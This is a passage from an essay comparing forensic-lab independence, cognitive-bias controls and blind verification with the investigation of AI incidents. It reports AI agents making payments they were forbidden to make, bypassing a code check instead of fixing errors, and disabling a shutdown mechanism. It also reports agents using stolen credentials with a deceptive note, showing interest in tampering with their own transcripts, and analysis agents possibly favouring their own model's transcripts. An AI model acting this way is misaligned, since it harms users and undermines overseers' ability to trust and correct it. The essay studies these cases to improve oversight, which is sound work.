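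In January 2021, an official at ANAB, the board that accredited the laboratory, was "confident" that the laboratory was following its protocols, according to WTOP's *Embattled DC crime lab has accreditation suspended* (2021). The experts' final report, in March, persuaded the board otherwise. On 2 April, ANAB (2021) suspended the laboratory's accreditation and wrote that it had credible evidence of deliberate concealment from ANAB's assessors. The laboratory's own review of a complaint about one of its ballistics findings had recommended no further action, according to the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *Addendum Report of Complaint Inquiry Review*.

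The laboratory's independence from prosecutors did not make it candid about its mistakes. A separate agency has a reputation to protect, and its managers may be especially reluctant to admit an error to the prosecutors the law was supposed to free them from. The error also counts against the idea that the prosecutors only wanted convictions, since a false link between two killings would have helped a prosecution.

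The prosecutors, however, had gone around the oversight system that the 2011 law created. The laboratory complained that its scientific advisory board had asked for the audit's source materials and not received them, according to Criminal Legal News' *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Firearms Examination Unit Under Fire*. Washington City Paper reports that Mayor Muriel Bowser wrote to the city's lawmakers that an independent laboratory might not be viable when one of its users had such influence over its workload and accreditation. She feared "a repeated cycle", and had some reason to, because in 2015 criticism from the prosecutors' experts had led to a suspension of DNA testing and the departure of the laboratory's first director. FOX 5 DC's *DC's crime lab could regain accreditation* attributes the 2021 failure to weak legislation, a lack of resources and the prosecutors' decision to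 act outside the legal structure.

The prosecutors were right that the laboratory had serious faults, but a laboratory is hardly independent if its most powerful customer can commission an inquiry on its own terms whenever it dislikes the results. The law could have given a neutral body the power to open an inquiry and see the case files. Because it did not, only the prosecutors had both a reason to investigate and the money to do so, and they were a party to the cases.

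The audit had examined firearms cases, but the suspension also stopped the laboratory's DNA, drug and fingerprint work. WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation* (2023) reports that the chief federal prosecutor said the suspension was preventing his office from charging some suspects. The DNA and drug units regained their accreditation in late 2023 and the fingerprint unit in January 2025. The DC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Bowser Announces Reaccreditation of DC Department of Forensic Sciences* (2025) does not list the firearms unit among those the board had reaccredited. In a country with a single public investigator of AI incidents, a scandal over one inquiry could similarly halt all the others.

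### England after the Forensic Science Service

England and Wales had a national laboratory at arm's length from the government, the Forensic Science Service, which charged the police for its work from 1991. The government closed it in March 2012, citing losses of £2 million a month, and expected private companies to take its place. The Westminster Commission on Forensic Science's *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025) reports that police forces, which had to cut their budgets and found outside testing easy to cut, reduced their spending on outside laboratories by 40% between 2010 and 2016 and did more of the work themselves. Companies bid so low for the remaining contracts that several got into trouble. One firm, Eurofins, now does more than 85% of the outside work.

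Police forces spend about £550 million a year on forensics, while outside suppliers receive about £90 million, according to the government's 2026 plans for police reform. The police gained control of most forensic work without Parliament deciding that they should. Developers could gain control of AI incident investigations in a similar way if outside investigations stay slow and expensive, because a developer can always offer a quicker one of its own.

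It is much harder to show that the evidence became less impartial. New Scientist surveyed forensic scientists shortly before the service closed, and 76% of those who replied predicted that the closure would make forensic evidence less impartial, but their profession was losing its largest employer. Nearly 28% said they sometimes felt pressure to produce a particular result, so the arm's-length service had not protected everyone from it. There is no count of errors before and after 2012 that could settle the matter.

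The old service also had backlogs and made mistakes. Angela Gallop, who co-chaired the Westminster Commission, says that private laboratories helped to solve several murders, including that of the teenager Stephen Lawrence, after earlier scientists had missed evidence. She is known for setting up private laboratories and favours reviving the market, so she has an interest in this comparison. But her commission also reports that some of these companies later failed, which weakens the case for the market.

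The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for police and private laboratories, has struggled to enforce them. Gallop told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Forensic science*, 2025) that when police forces cannot meet an accreditation deadline, they warn that the system will collapse without them, and the regulator postpones the deadline. In *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, the committee worries that the regulator may also hesitate to punish Eurofins, because the courts cannot do without it. A regulator of AI investigators would have the same difficulty enforcing standards if only one or two teams could do the work.

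The government now plans a national forensic service run by the police. Gallop called this "a major misstep" in a letter to the policing minister, according to The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* (2026). The Lords committee prefers a "sterile corridor" between police and scientists, as in Scotland, where the laboratories answer to the authority that oversees the police force rather than to its chief constable. As *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (Miller, 2026) points out, the government showed little enthusiasm for this idea in its April reply and relied instead on the regulator, which has 14 staff.

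### The laboratory directors' objections

Many American laboratory directors have opposed full separation, partly because of the cost. A police department provides its laboratory with buildings, computer systems and personnel staff, which a separate laboratory has to pay for itself. This is a fair objection from a small laboratory, but some of the saving appears only because the laboratory's accounts leave out costs that the police department covers. Private suppliers in England complained to the National Audit Office that police laboratories looked cheaper because they used police premises without charge. Houston's experience also suggests that a police department may provide a building without maintaining it.

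Another objection is that scientists will lose touch with detectives. *Potential Unintended Consequences of the Movement Toward Forensic Laboratory Independence* (2015) argues that the National Academies concentrated on protecting innocent suspects and largely ignored the danger that guilty people would escape. It draws on research into rape kits, the sets of samples that nurses and doctors collect after a sexual assault. American police had stored nearly 170,000 kits without sending them to a laboratory. In Houston, police, scientists and prosecutors had to work together to deal with the backlog. Examiners of bullets and cartridge cases also need to know what investigators want to find out, and separating the laboratory further from the police gives evidence and messages more chances to get lost.

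The untested rape kits are weak evidence for keeping laboratories under police control. Police failed to send the kits for testing at a time when many laboratories belonged to police departments, so belonging to the same organisation evidently did not ensure good communication. At the North Dakota hearing, a victims' organisation cited research on untested kits in Texas and Michigan to support separating laboratories from the police. The 2015 paper, however, used studies from the same two states to warn against separation.

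English experience supports the objection better. Scientists at private laboratories told the Westminster Commission that police sent them isolated items with little explanation. In one alleged kicking, the expert received the shoes but not the trousers, which limited what the expert could conclude. But the commission also describes a project in which police and an outside supplier cut the time for drug tests from 100 days to three. Separate organisations can work closely if someone pays for the meetings and decides who may ask for what. AI investigators need this contact even more, since only the developer's staff can tell them which records exist. The METR team's return visits to OpenAI show how much investigators can gain from asking again.

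Directors also fear political exposure. A police chief can defend the laboratory's budget before a city council that cares about crime, while the head of a separate laboratory has few allies. Washington's troubles make this a serious concern. Houston responded by placing a board between the laboratory and the mayor, but the board cannot levy taxes, so a mayor who wanted a weaker laboratory could underfund it over several budgets.

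### Annie Dookhan and Missy Woods

Annie Dookhan was a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston run by the Massachusetts Department of Public Health, not the police. Between 2003 and 2012 she reported results for several times as many samples as her average colleague, partly by identifying drugs on sight and recording tests she had not done. She sometimes added drugs to samples so that a retest would match her result. Her colleagues had raised doubts, but her managers valued her output. In 2011 her managers discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing for them, and they waited months before telling prosecutors.

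Dookhan's misconduct came fully to light only after the state police took over the laboratory in July 2012 for budgetary reasons. She pleaded guilty in 2013, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases. Although the public health department paid her salary, she exchanged friendly emails with prosecutors and seemed to regard herself as one of their team.

Missy Woods, by contrast, worked in a police agency, the Colorado Bureau of Investigation. She too was a fast, highly regarded analyst. In September 2023 an intern studying the value of certain swabs from rape kits noticed something odd in Woods's old DNA results, according to the bureau's internal inquiry, *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024). Colleagues had questioned her work almost a decade earlier. *When Safeguards Falter*, by Madrid and Luther, recounts that a 2018 review acknowledged these concerns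 but never reached the bureau's top managers, and she returned to work. In more than 30 sexual assault cases she had removed or played down traces of male DNA and reported that there was none.

Prosecutors accused Woods of mishandling data in more than 1,000 cases, and the scandal lengthened the wait for rape kit results, which reached 554 days, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Miranda Gordon Justice For Survivors Act of 2025 Becomes Law* (2025). Woods pleaded guilty to perjury and other crimes, and a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison on 8 September 2026, according to AP's *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026).

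According to Forensic Magazine's *Report Offers Recommendations in Wake of CBI DNA Scandal*, an outside assessment of the Colorado laboratory made 52 recommendations, the most significant being to move it out of the bureau into its own division. The laboratory would still belong to the Department of Public Safety, which also runs the state's highway police. But the assessment's main criticism was that earlier managers had cared too much about output, a problem Massachusetts also had in a laboratory run by public health officials. A wish to please the police is a poor explanation for what Woods did, since missing traces of male DNA would usually help a suspect. A wish to finish quickly explains it better, and separating the laboratory from the police would not remove that wish. An AI investigator with a deadline and hundreds of unread transcripts would also be tempted to rush, whoever employed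 her.

Separation might have made more difference after the misconduct was discovered. Kiowa County Press' *Former CBI employee Missy Woods pleads guilty in DNA fraud case* reports that the bureau's director blamed a single individual, while the outside assessment criticised the culture in which she worked. The bureau also decided which of her cases were suspect. It had classed the DNA testing in Michael Clark's murder case as untainted, but an independent laboratory's retest was inconsistent with some of her conclusions, according to Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026). A court vacated Clark's conviction after he had served more than 12 years, and he is awaiting a retrial. Anthropic's first search of its own records also missed an incident, which turned up only when staff prepared for an outside review. An organisation can make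 such a mistake in good faith, but outsiders need to be able to check the cases it has declared clean as well as those where it has admitted a problem.

### Who investigates a failed laboratory

A second drug laboratory scandal in Massachusetts shows why the choice of investigator matters. In January 2013 police arrested Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's laboratory in Amherst, for stealing drugs from evidence. The attorney general's office prosecuted her and told the courts that her misconduct had begun only about six months earlier. The office had treatment worksheets in her handwriting showing that she had used drugs at work well before then, but it did not give them to the defendants who asked for evidence. She had been taking the laboratory's drugs for about eight years. In 2017 a judge found that two of the office's former lawyers had committed a fraud on the court.

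The finding that Farak had stolen drugs for only six months suited the prosecutors, because every extra month put more convictions at risk. It was also easy to defend, since she had been stealing drugs during those months. In an AI investigation, if the party that benefits from a short period also holds evidence that the problem lasted longer, someone else should choose the dates.

#### The Coverdell certificate

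Congress had tried to deal with this problem in 2004 by adding a condition to federal Coverdell grants, which help state and local laboratories buy equipment, train staff and reduce backlogs. Applicants had to certify that a government body had an appropriate process for conducting independent external investigations of serious negligence or misconduct.

The Justice Department's Inspector General examined the rule twice. His office found in 2005 that the department had not required applicants to name the investigating body, so nobody could easily check whether one existed. The department then began asking for names. For a second report in January 2008, his staff contacted the listed bodies and found that about a third did not meet the requirement. Some lacked the authority to investigate, and others lacked the resources or a suitable process. The department's guidance also did not require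 laboratories to refer allegations to the bodies they had named.

A laboratory could therefore sign the certificate, receive the grant and still handle a scandal internally. Some applicants may have misunderstood the rule rather than evaded it, because the department had explained it badly. Either way, the result was much the same for a defendant whose evidence needed to be re-examined. AI developers could respond in the same way to a law that only required them to name an outside investigator. Someone would have to ask the investigator whether it had the staff and legal authority to investigate, and check that the developer had to report incidents to it.

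#### Texas and the Willingham fire

Texas created the Forensic Science Commission in 2005, partly in response to Houston and partly to satisfy the Coverdell rule. Most of its nine members are scientists, and the others include a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Anyone can complain to it about professional negligence or misconduct in forensic work, and laboratories must report their own serious failures. The commission does not decide guilt, and courts cannot admit its written reports as evidence, which makes it a little easier for laboratories to be frank. It later gained the power to accredit laboratories and license their analysts.

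One of its first cases concerned Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed in 2004 for setting a fire that killed his three daughters in 1991. The Innocence Project complained to the commission in 2006 that the arson evidence was unscientific. The commission hired a fire scientist, Craig Beyler, who concluded in an August 2009 report that the original investigators had no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. The commission arranged to question Beyler in public on 2 October.

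Two days before the meeting, Governor Rick Perry replaced the chairman, Sam Bassett, and two other members. Perry had refused to delay Willingham's execution and was facing a contested primary the following March. The new chairman, district attorney John Bradley, cancelled the meeting. The members' terms had expired, as Perry's defenders pointed out, and Perry called the changes normal, but he could have left the members in place for another few weeks. Bassett said that the governor's lawyers had already told him they were unhappy with the direction of the inquiry.

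The commission returned to the case and in April 2011 published recommendations for improving fire investigations. That July the state's attorney general ruled that the commission could not investigate evidence that laboratories had tested before September 2005. The commission closed the case without deciding whether anyone had been negligent. As at OpenAI, a limit on dates kept investigators from the central question, but in Texas the limit came from the attorney general's reading of a law, not from the organisation under investigation.

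Willingham's case is a warning for anyone who wants a public body to investigate AI. The commission was independent of the fire investigators whose work it was examining, but not of a governor with a stake in the answer. A rule keeping members in office until they finished any open inquiry could have prevented the replacements. Texas has instead given the governor more control over appointments. In 2009 he shared them with two other officials, but he now makes all nine, although he must choose the two lawyers from lists that their professional associations supply.

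The commission nevertheless became more effective. In 2013 the legislature widened the commission's powers to cover older evidence and unaccredited methods. In 2016 the commission recommended that courts stop admitting bite mark comparisons until research supported them. That year it also audited the Austin police DNA laboratory and found serious faults, and the police closed it. Austin later moved its forensic work out of the police department.

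## Controlling what the analyst knows

An examiner in a laboratory independent of the police can still hear about a confession before she looks at a fingerprint. Telling her to ignore it does not work well, so some laboratories keep such information from her, at least until she has written down what she sees. Investigators of AI incidents could similarly withhold information from the people who read transcripts, although those readers need more context than a fingerprint examiner does.

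### Sequential unmasking

In December 2007 a group of scientists and lawyers met in Washington to discuss how expectations influence DNA analysts. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, published the procedure they recommended. Sequential unmasking means giving the examiner information in a fixed order and having her record her judgment before she sees the next item. For a sample from a sexual assault that mixes several people's DNA, it works like this:

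1. The analyst reads the chart from the crime sample alone. She records which alleles (variants of the DNA at each location tested) are present, how many people probably contributed, and how likely it is that the test missed something.
2. She writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. She sees the profile of the victim, whose DNA she expects to find, works out what the unknown person contributed, and updates her list.
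4. She calculates how common the profiles that fit the list are in the population.
5. She sees the suspects' profiles and compares them with the list.

Suppose that at one location the chart has clear peaks for alleles 11, 14 and 16, and a faint peak for 12 that may be noise. The victim has 11 and 14. If two people contributed and the test missed nothing, a suspect with 12 and 16 fits only if the faint peak is real. An analyst who knows the suspect's profile has a reason to see the faint peak as real. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst has to decide whether it is real before seeing that profile.

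The 2008 version let the analyst revise her first reading as often as she liked, provided she documented the changes. The FBI examiner in the Mayfield case changed five of his seven original details after seeing Mayfield's print, and this rule would have allowed him to do so. Dror, Thompson and colleagues pointed out in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) that documenting a change makes bias easier to spot but does not prevent it. They proposed a stricter version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, which limits later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add details but not delete any.

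Their most useful suggestion was to have the examiner record how confident she is in each detail before she sees the reference material, such as a suspect's print. She could then revise a tentative reading fairly freely, but if she changed a confident one, another examiner who did not know her first result would review it. The laboratory could also forbid changes to confident readings, but this seems too strict, because a suspect's print sometimes reveals a detail she missed. If she has little confidence in many of the details, several examiners could assess the evidence separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees a suspect's print.

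In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the method to cover work that does not involve comparing two samples, such as pathology and digital forensics. Their version orders information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a pathologist, for example, should examine the body before hearing about the circumstances. The expanded version is meant to reduce inconsistency as well as bias. In one study, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time.

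### Case managers and the relevance test

In the 2008 proposal, a case manager decides what the analyst sees. The case manager knows the whole case, chooses what to test and how, and passes on only what the analyst needs. For example, the analyst may need to know that a stain came from denim, because the material can affect how she extracts the DNA, but she does not need to know whose jeans they were.

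Information is relevant if a competent examiner needs it to answer her question from the evidence. A confession is therefore irrelevant to a fingerprint examiner. Relevance depends on the task, so the type of crime may be relevant to someone interpreting bloodstains but not to a fingerprint examiner.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the expanded method into a worksheet. The case manager scores each item from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance, and the examiner receives items with high scores late or never. The paper's suggested scores for a confession are 5 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, and for a colleague's opinion they are 4 and 5. The suspect's print gets 4 for biasing power but only 1 for irrelevance, because the examiner cannot make a comparison without it. The examiner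 therefore receives it, but only after describing the print from the crime scene. The scores draw on experiments but are still judgments, and two case managers could disagree about them.

The worksheet also covers computer searches, which rank the candidates by similarity and so suggest an answer. A second analyst runs the search and shuffles the list. The examiner compares all the candidates and records her conclusion before she sees the ranking. If the ranking changes her mind, she has to explain why.

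Some examiners object that context makes them more accurate. William Thompson, who signed the 2008 proposal, examined this objection with a mathematical model, as *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes. He showed that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it lowers the examiner's standard for declaring a match.

To illustrate his result, suppose an examiner declares a match for 80% of the suspects who left the print and 0.1% of those who did not. A match is 800 times as likely for the right person as for a wrong one. After hearing about confessions, she relaxes her standard, and the figures rise to 85% and 0.5%. She now identifies slightly more of the suspects who left the print, but she also matches five times as many who did not, and a match is only 170 times as likely for the right person. A developer's reassuring account would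 probably have the opposite effect on an AI investigator, leading her to require stronger evidence before finding a deliberate breach and so to miss more of them.

### Use in working laboratories

When the 2008 proposal appeared, the biologist Jeffrey Wells replied that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so nobody would know whether the new procedure had done any good. Krane and colleagues answered that scientists in most fields use blind procedures without waiting for such proof, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to bias. Brent Ostrum then checked the studies they had cited and found that several used students as subjects. One of the others, with 180 mental health experts, found no statistically significant bias. Later research has made the existence of bias much harder to dispute, but it is still a reasonable objection that nobody would know whether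 the procedure had helped.

Several laboratories have nevertheless adopted parts of the method. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on examining the crime scene print first, partly in response to the Inspector General's findings on Mayfield. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a Dutch police practice in which only the examiner who assesses a mark's quality and decides how thoroughly to search knows the context of the case. The other examiners see little more than a case number and do not work on cases from their own region, so they are less likely to recognise a crime they have heard about.

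*Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes a bloodstain protocol that a New Zealand forensic agency designed after consulting managers and staff. The agency aimed to remove irrelevant context while disrupting their work as little as possible. In Costa Rica, the section that examines disputed documents piloted a combination of training, Linear Sequential Unmasking and blind tests. The US Department of Justice, which helped with a study tour, described the pilot as a foundation for wider use and noted that very few laboratories had successfully introduced significant measures against bias.

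These examples show that laboratories can fit the method into ordinary work. They are much weaker evidence that it prevents errors, because in real cases a laboratory rarely learns the true answer. It can count how often examiners changed their minds after seeing a suspect's print, but not how often they were right to. First-hand accounts are scarce, as Quigley-McBride and colleagues found, so there is no good general estimate of the resources required. Most of these are presumably staff time, since somebody has to screen each file and examiners have to write more down. A laboratory with a single examiner in a speciality would also have to find someone else to act as case manager.

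### Whether an agent knew it was breaking the rules

In the invoice case, the transcript shows that the agent made payments that its instructions prohibited, but not whether it knew it was breaking the rule. The developer needs to find out, because the answer affects the remedy. If the agent misunderstood its permissions, a filter that asks for approval before each payment may be enough, but an agent that knowingly ignored the ban might look for a way around the filter.

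*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the term "model forensics" for this kind of inquiry into why a model acted as it did. The post classes a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew the action went against the user's intentions, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. It treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations, so investigators do not first have to settle whether a model has a mind.

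The same action usually fits several motives. Investigators who can run the model again can test them by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible explanation for the payments | Change to the rerun | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knew about the ban and ignored it | State the ban more forcefully | It still pays |
| It took the password as permission | State that finding a password does not give permission | It stops |
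| It thought the accounts were part of a test | Make it unmistakable that the money is real | It stops |
| It had lost track of the ban | Repeat the ban just before the payment | It stops |

One rerun is rarely conclusive. A reminder might also stop an agent that knew about the ban all along but now expects someone to check. Investigators have to make several changes and see which explanation fits all the results.

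The post describes an investigation of this kind into the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Its task was to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, and the check blocked the model from saving anything until it fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, which its instructions did not allow. It often wrote remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

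When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the model used workarounds less often, as one would expect if it was avoiding effort. They also asked it about the situation in the third person, and it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. When they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly. The post concludes that the model was lazy, but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment.

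That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The last test measures whether the model hides what it has done, and people often knowingly break rules without hiding it. The post also acknowledges that the model may have suspected it was being tested or failed to understand the choice.

The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The list is a useful warning against assuming the worst, but it does not show how often the innocent explanation is correct. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents was also fairly innocent, and the company later withdrew it.

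Some of the ten explanations are also not very reassuring. In one, a model acted too aggressively because its drive to finish the task outweighed the risk. A customer who lost data that way would probably not be satisfied with that explanation.

The post suggests a good way to test the investigators. Researchers would prepare two models that do the same harmful thing, one knowingly and the other by mistake, and see whether the investigators incriminate only the first in their report.

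Reruns require the model, the original files and a close copy of the original environment. If any of these is missing, as in the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators have to infer motives mostly from transcripts, so it matters more to control what the people reading those transcripts know.

### What a transcript reader should see, and when

Before anyone starts reading, the team should write down what would count as the agent knowing that its action was not allowed. In the invoice case, the agent might count as knowing if it wrote, before paying, that the ban covered what it was about to do. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which would clearly meet a similar rule. Another asked itself whether the attack was ethical and within its task, which would not meet the rule without an answer.

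Definitions can change the results a great deal. Using AI tools, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other forms of tampering. An investigator who chose between these definitions after seeing the figures could pick the one that fit her expectations.

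A case manager could then give the reader the material in this order:

| Step | What the reader receives | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's task, permissions and tools | Which actions would break the rules |
| 2 | Its commands and the software's replies, up to the disputed action | Whether it broke a rule, and how sure she is |
| 3 | Its written reasoning for the same period | Whether it knew, and how sure she is |
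| 4 | What happened afterwards, and similar runs | Any change of mind, with reasons |
| 5 | Other readers' answers, the model's name and the developer's account | Any change of mind, with reasons |

The case manager shows the analyst the agent's actions before its reasoning, because the reasoning is both evidence and something like a suspect's own statement. Forensic scientists have the same difficulty with handwriting and voice samples, where the meaning of the words can bias the examiner. An agent that writes a plausible justification before each step may lead the analyst to accept the steps. But the analyst cannot judge what the agent knew without reading its reasoning, so the case manager can delay the reasoning but not withhold it.

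Later events can also mislead the analyst. Two of the eleven invoices were fraudulent, which makes the agent's conduct look worse but is irrelevant to whether the agent understood the ban when it paid them.

The developer's account usually mixes facts with explanations, and the case manager should separate them. For example, Anthropic reported telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The reader needs this fact at step 1 because it was part of the instructions. The case manager should withhold Anthropic's first conclusion, that Claude had believed the statement, until step 5. The reader does not need the model's name to interpret a passage, and the name may remind her of what she has heard about that model's safety. She never needs to know which release the findings could delay.

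The case manager should also conduct the interviews. At OpenAI, the same three investigators read the transcripts and interviewed nine researchers, so the researchers' beliefs could have influenced how they read the transcripts. One investigator could have conducted the interviews while the other two read the transcripts and submitted written questions. Krane and colleagues recommended an "information firewall" because case managers can reveal information by accident. For example, a reader who is asked to look again at a particular passage can infer that somebody disliked her first answer.

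The developer should not act as case manager. OpenAI selected the roughly 285 transcripts that the METR team worked with on its first two visits, and so made some of the decisions a case manager would make. Even if the investigators had heard no one's opinions, the sample could still have favoured one explanation.

The reading itself would not take very long. At twenty minutes per passage, one reader can judge 100 passages in about 33 hours, so two readers working separately could each finish within a week. That would noticeably lengthen a six-day inquiry, but not an eight-week one.

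### AI tools that read transcripts

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a note that made the change sound harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode. It replied that the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board and might have believed that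 the project's owner approved too. The other agents were taking part in the same attack, so their approval did little to justify the behaviour.

The investigators did not notice any outright lies from either analysis agent. They worried that the summaries made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was, which would help a developer that wanted to play down an incident. They also worried that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, which would make the incident sound more dramatic.

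GPT-5.6 Sol may have been protecting its own kind, but any model might adopt an agent's point of view after reading a very long account written from it. The investigators' experience with one model cannot separate these explanations. A direct test would give GPT-5.6 Sol and a model from another company the same set of transcripts, some from each model. If each was more lenient towards its own transcripts, kinship would be the likely cause. If both were equally lenient towards all the transcripts, the better remedy would be to show them the actions before the reasoning. Until somebody has run this test on the models in question, investigators should avoid using a suspect model as the only reader.

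A person who has read the developer's explanation cannot forget it, but investigators can start a fresh copy of an AI model that has never seen it. They could give the same passage to one set of copies with the developer's explanation, to a second set with a critic's explanation and to a third with neither. If the answers differ between sets, the explanations are influencing how the copies read the passage, and human readers should interpret it without seeing any of the answers. The instructions are also a complete record of what the investigators told each copy, whereas a human examiner's file cannot fully record what the examiner was told.

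Investigators should publish those instructions along with any changes to them. Wijk and colleagues adjusted theirs during the inquiry and got somewhat better results. That was sensible, but an investigator who keeps changing the instructions until the answers look right may end up with answers that just reflect what she already believed. A log of the changes would let outsiders see whether she was correcting a clear error, such as when one analysis agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

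The tools can bias people too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more like the criminal's when they believed the software had given it a high score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them as the criminal. An AI summary could similarly bias an investigator who reads it before the passage it describes. She should judge the passage before looking at the summary, as the fingerprint examiner does with the computer's ranking.

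### When investigators need the context

Withholding information works best when the question is narrow, but an inquiry into causes starts with a very broad one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the fraudulent financial product has at least five plausible causes, including poisoned training data, a model update and a weakness in the controls on the payment tool. An investigator who knew nothing about the system would not know where to look.

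Crime scene investigators have the same problem. Dror and Kukucka want them to form a first impression before they hear anything about the case, but *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the research, finds it unclear how this could work in practice. An investigator searching a house needs some idea of what may have happened there.

An AI inquiry can avoid part of this problem by dividing the work. The investigators who search for causes would have all the available information, and would send narrow questions to readers who did not. The readers would still need a glossary. On the agents' message board, for example, "poisoned" described an agent that had already seen the answer to its task by illegitimate means and expected to fail because of it. A reader without this explanation might think somebody had sabotaged the agent. The glossary should also go into the log, because the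 people who write it have their own views about the incident.

Hiding the model's identity is harder. A case manager can remove names, but the writing style may still reveal the model, especially to someone who reads transcripts for a living. An AI reader may recognise the style too. Rewriting the passages in neutral language would hide the style, but would also remove hesitations and odd phrasing that might help show what the agent understood.

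Analysts can't be kept blind to a famous incident. OpenAI had announced the attack eight days before the METR team began work. Analysts could at least write down what they had already heard and which explanation they expected to find, so that others could check whether their answers favored that explanation.

The shortage of qualified people affects some jobs more than others. Judging whether a passage meets a written rule does not require experience in training models, so a careful software engineer with no connection to the developer could do it. Using such an outsider would be the equivalent of the Dutch rule about regions. A case manager is harder to find because she must understand the system well enough to recognise what is relevant, and a team of three would lose one of its best readers to the job.

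## Blind verification and blind testing

A reader who has never heard the developer's explanation can still misread a transcript, so somebody has to check her work. When a crime laboratory verifies a result, the second examiner can ordinarily see the first examiner's conclusion and often her notes. Blind verification hides that conclusion, so the second examiner cannot simply defer to a respected colleague, as the FBI's examiners may have done in the Mayfield case. Some laboratories also run blind proficiency tests by slipping samples with known answers into ordinary casework, so that examiners do not know they are being tested.

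### How much a second examiner catches

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 first findings are wrong. A blind checker who misses one error in ten leaves 20 uncorrected. An informed checker, who knows the first answer and tends to go along with it, might miss six in ten and leave 120.

These figures are only illustrative. Informed checkers did much better in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), which tested 109 American fingerprint examiners and sent some of the wrong matches to other examiners for checking. In 15 checks under conditions the researchers considered unbiased, nobody agreed with the error. In another 85, the checker also saw two earlier conclusions, and three agreed with the error. The informed checkers therefore missed about 4% of the errors, compared with 60% in the illustration.

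But many of the wrong matches looked like clerical slips, which are easy to catch, and the checkers knew they were in a study. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, by Gardner, Kelley and Pan, examined an ordinary proficiency test and found verification "largely ineffective in reducing errors". How much an informed check achieves evidently depends on the kind of error and how hard the checker looks.

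Firearms work at Houston's laboratory allows a rough comparison of verification with and without blinding. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in eight of 40 blind verifications, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to discuss them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 test cases in which the second examiner could usually see the first one's answer. The laboratory recorded one such disagreement in those cases, although it did not begin documenting disagreements until 2018. The two sets of cases also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that examiners who can see a colleague's answer are less likely to form their own.

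### What independent examiners caught

After the Mayfield failure, an FBI review committee recommended a large test of fingerprint examiners. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The nonmatching pairs came from difficult searches of an FBI database of more than 58 million people, so the two prints in many of these pairs looked alike.

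In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners declared six false matches, a rate of 0.1%. When the prints came from the same finger, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time. Of the 169 examiners, 85% made this second error at least once, but 65% said they were unaware of having made it since their training.

No two examiners made the same false match. In five of the six cases, a large majority of the other examiners who saw the same pair correctly excluded it, so a blind second examiner would probably have caught the error. But six errors are too few to show that blind verification would catch nearly all false matches. The examiners also knew they were being tested, and two of the study's four authors worked for the FBI laboratory, which had an interest in the result.

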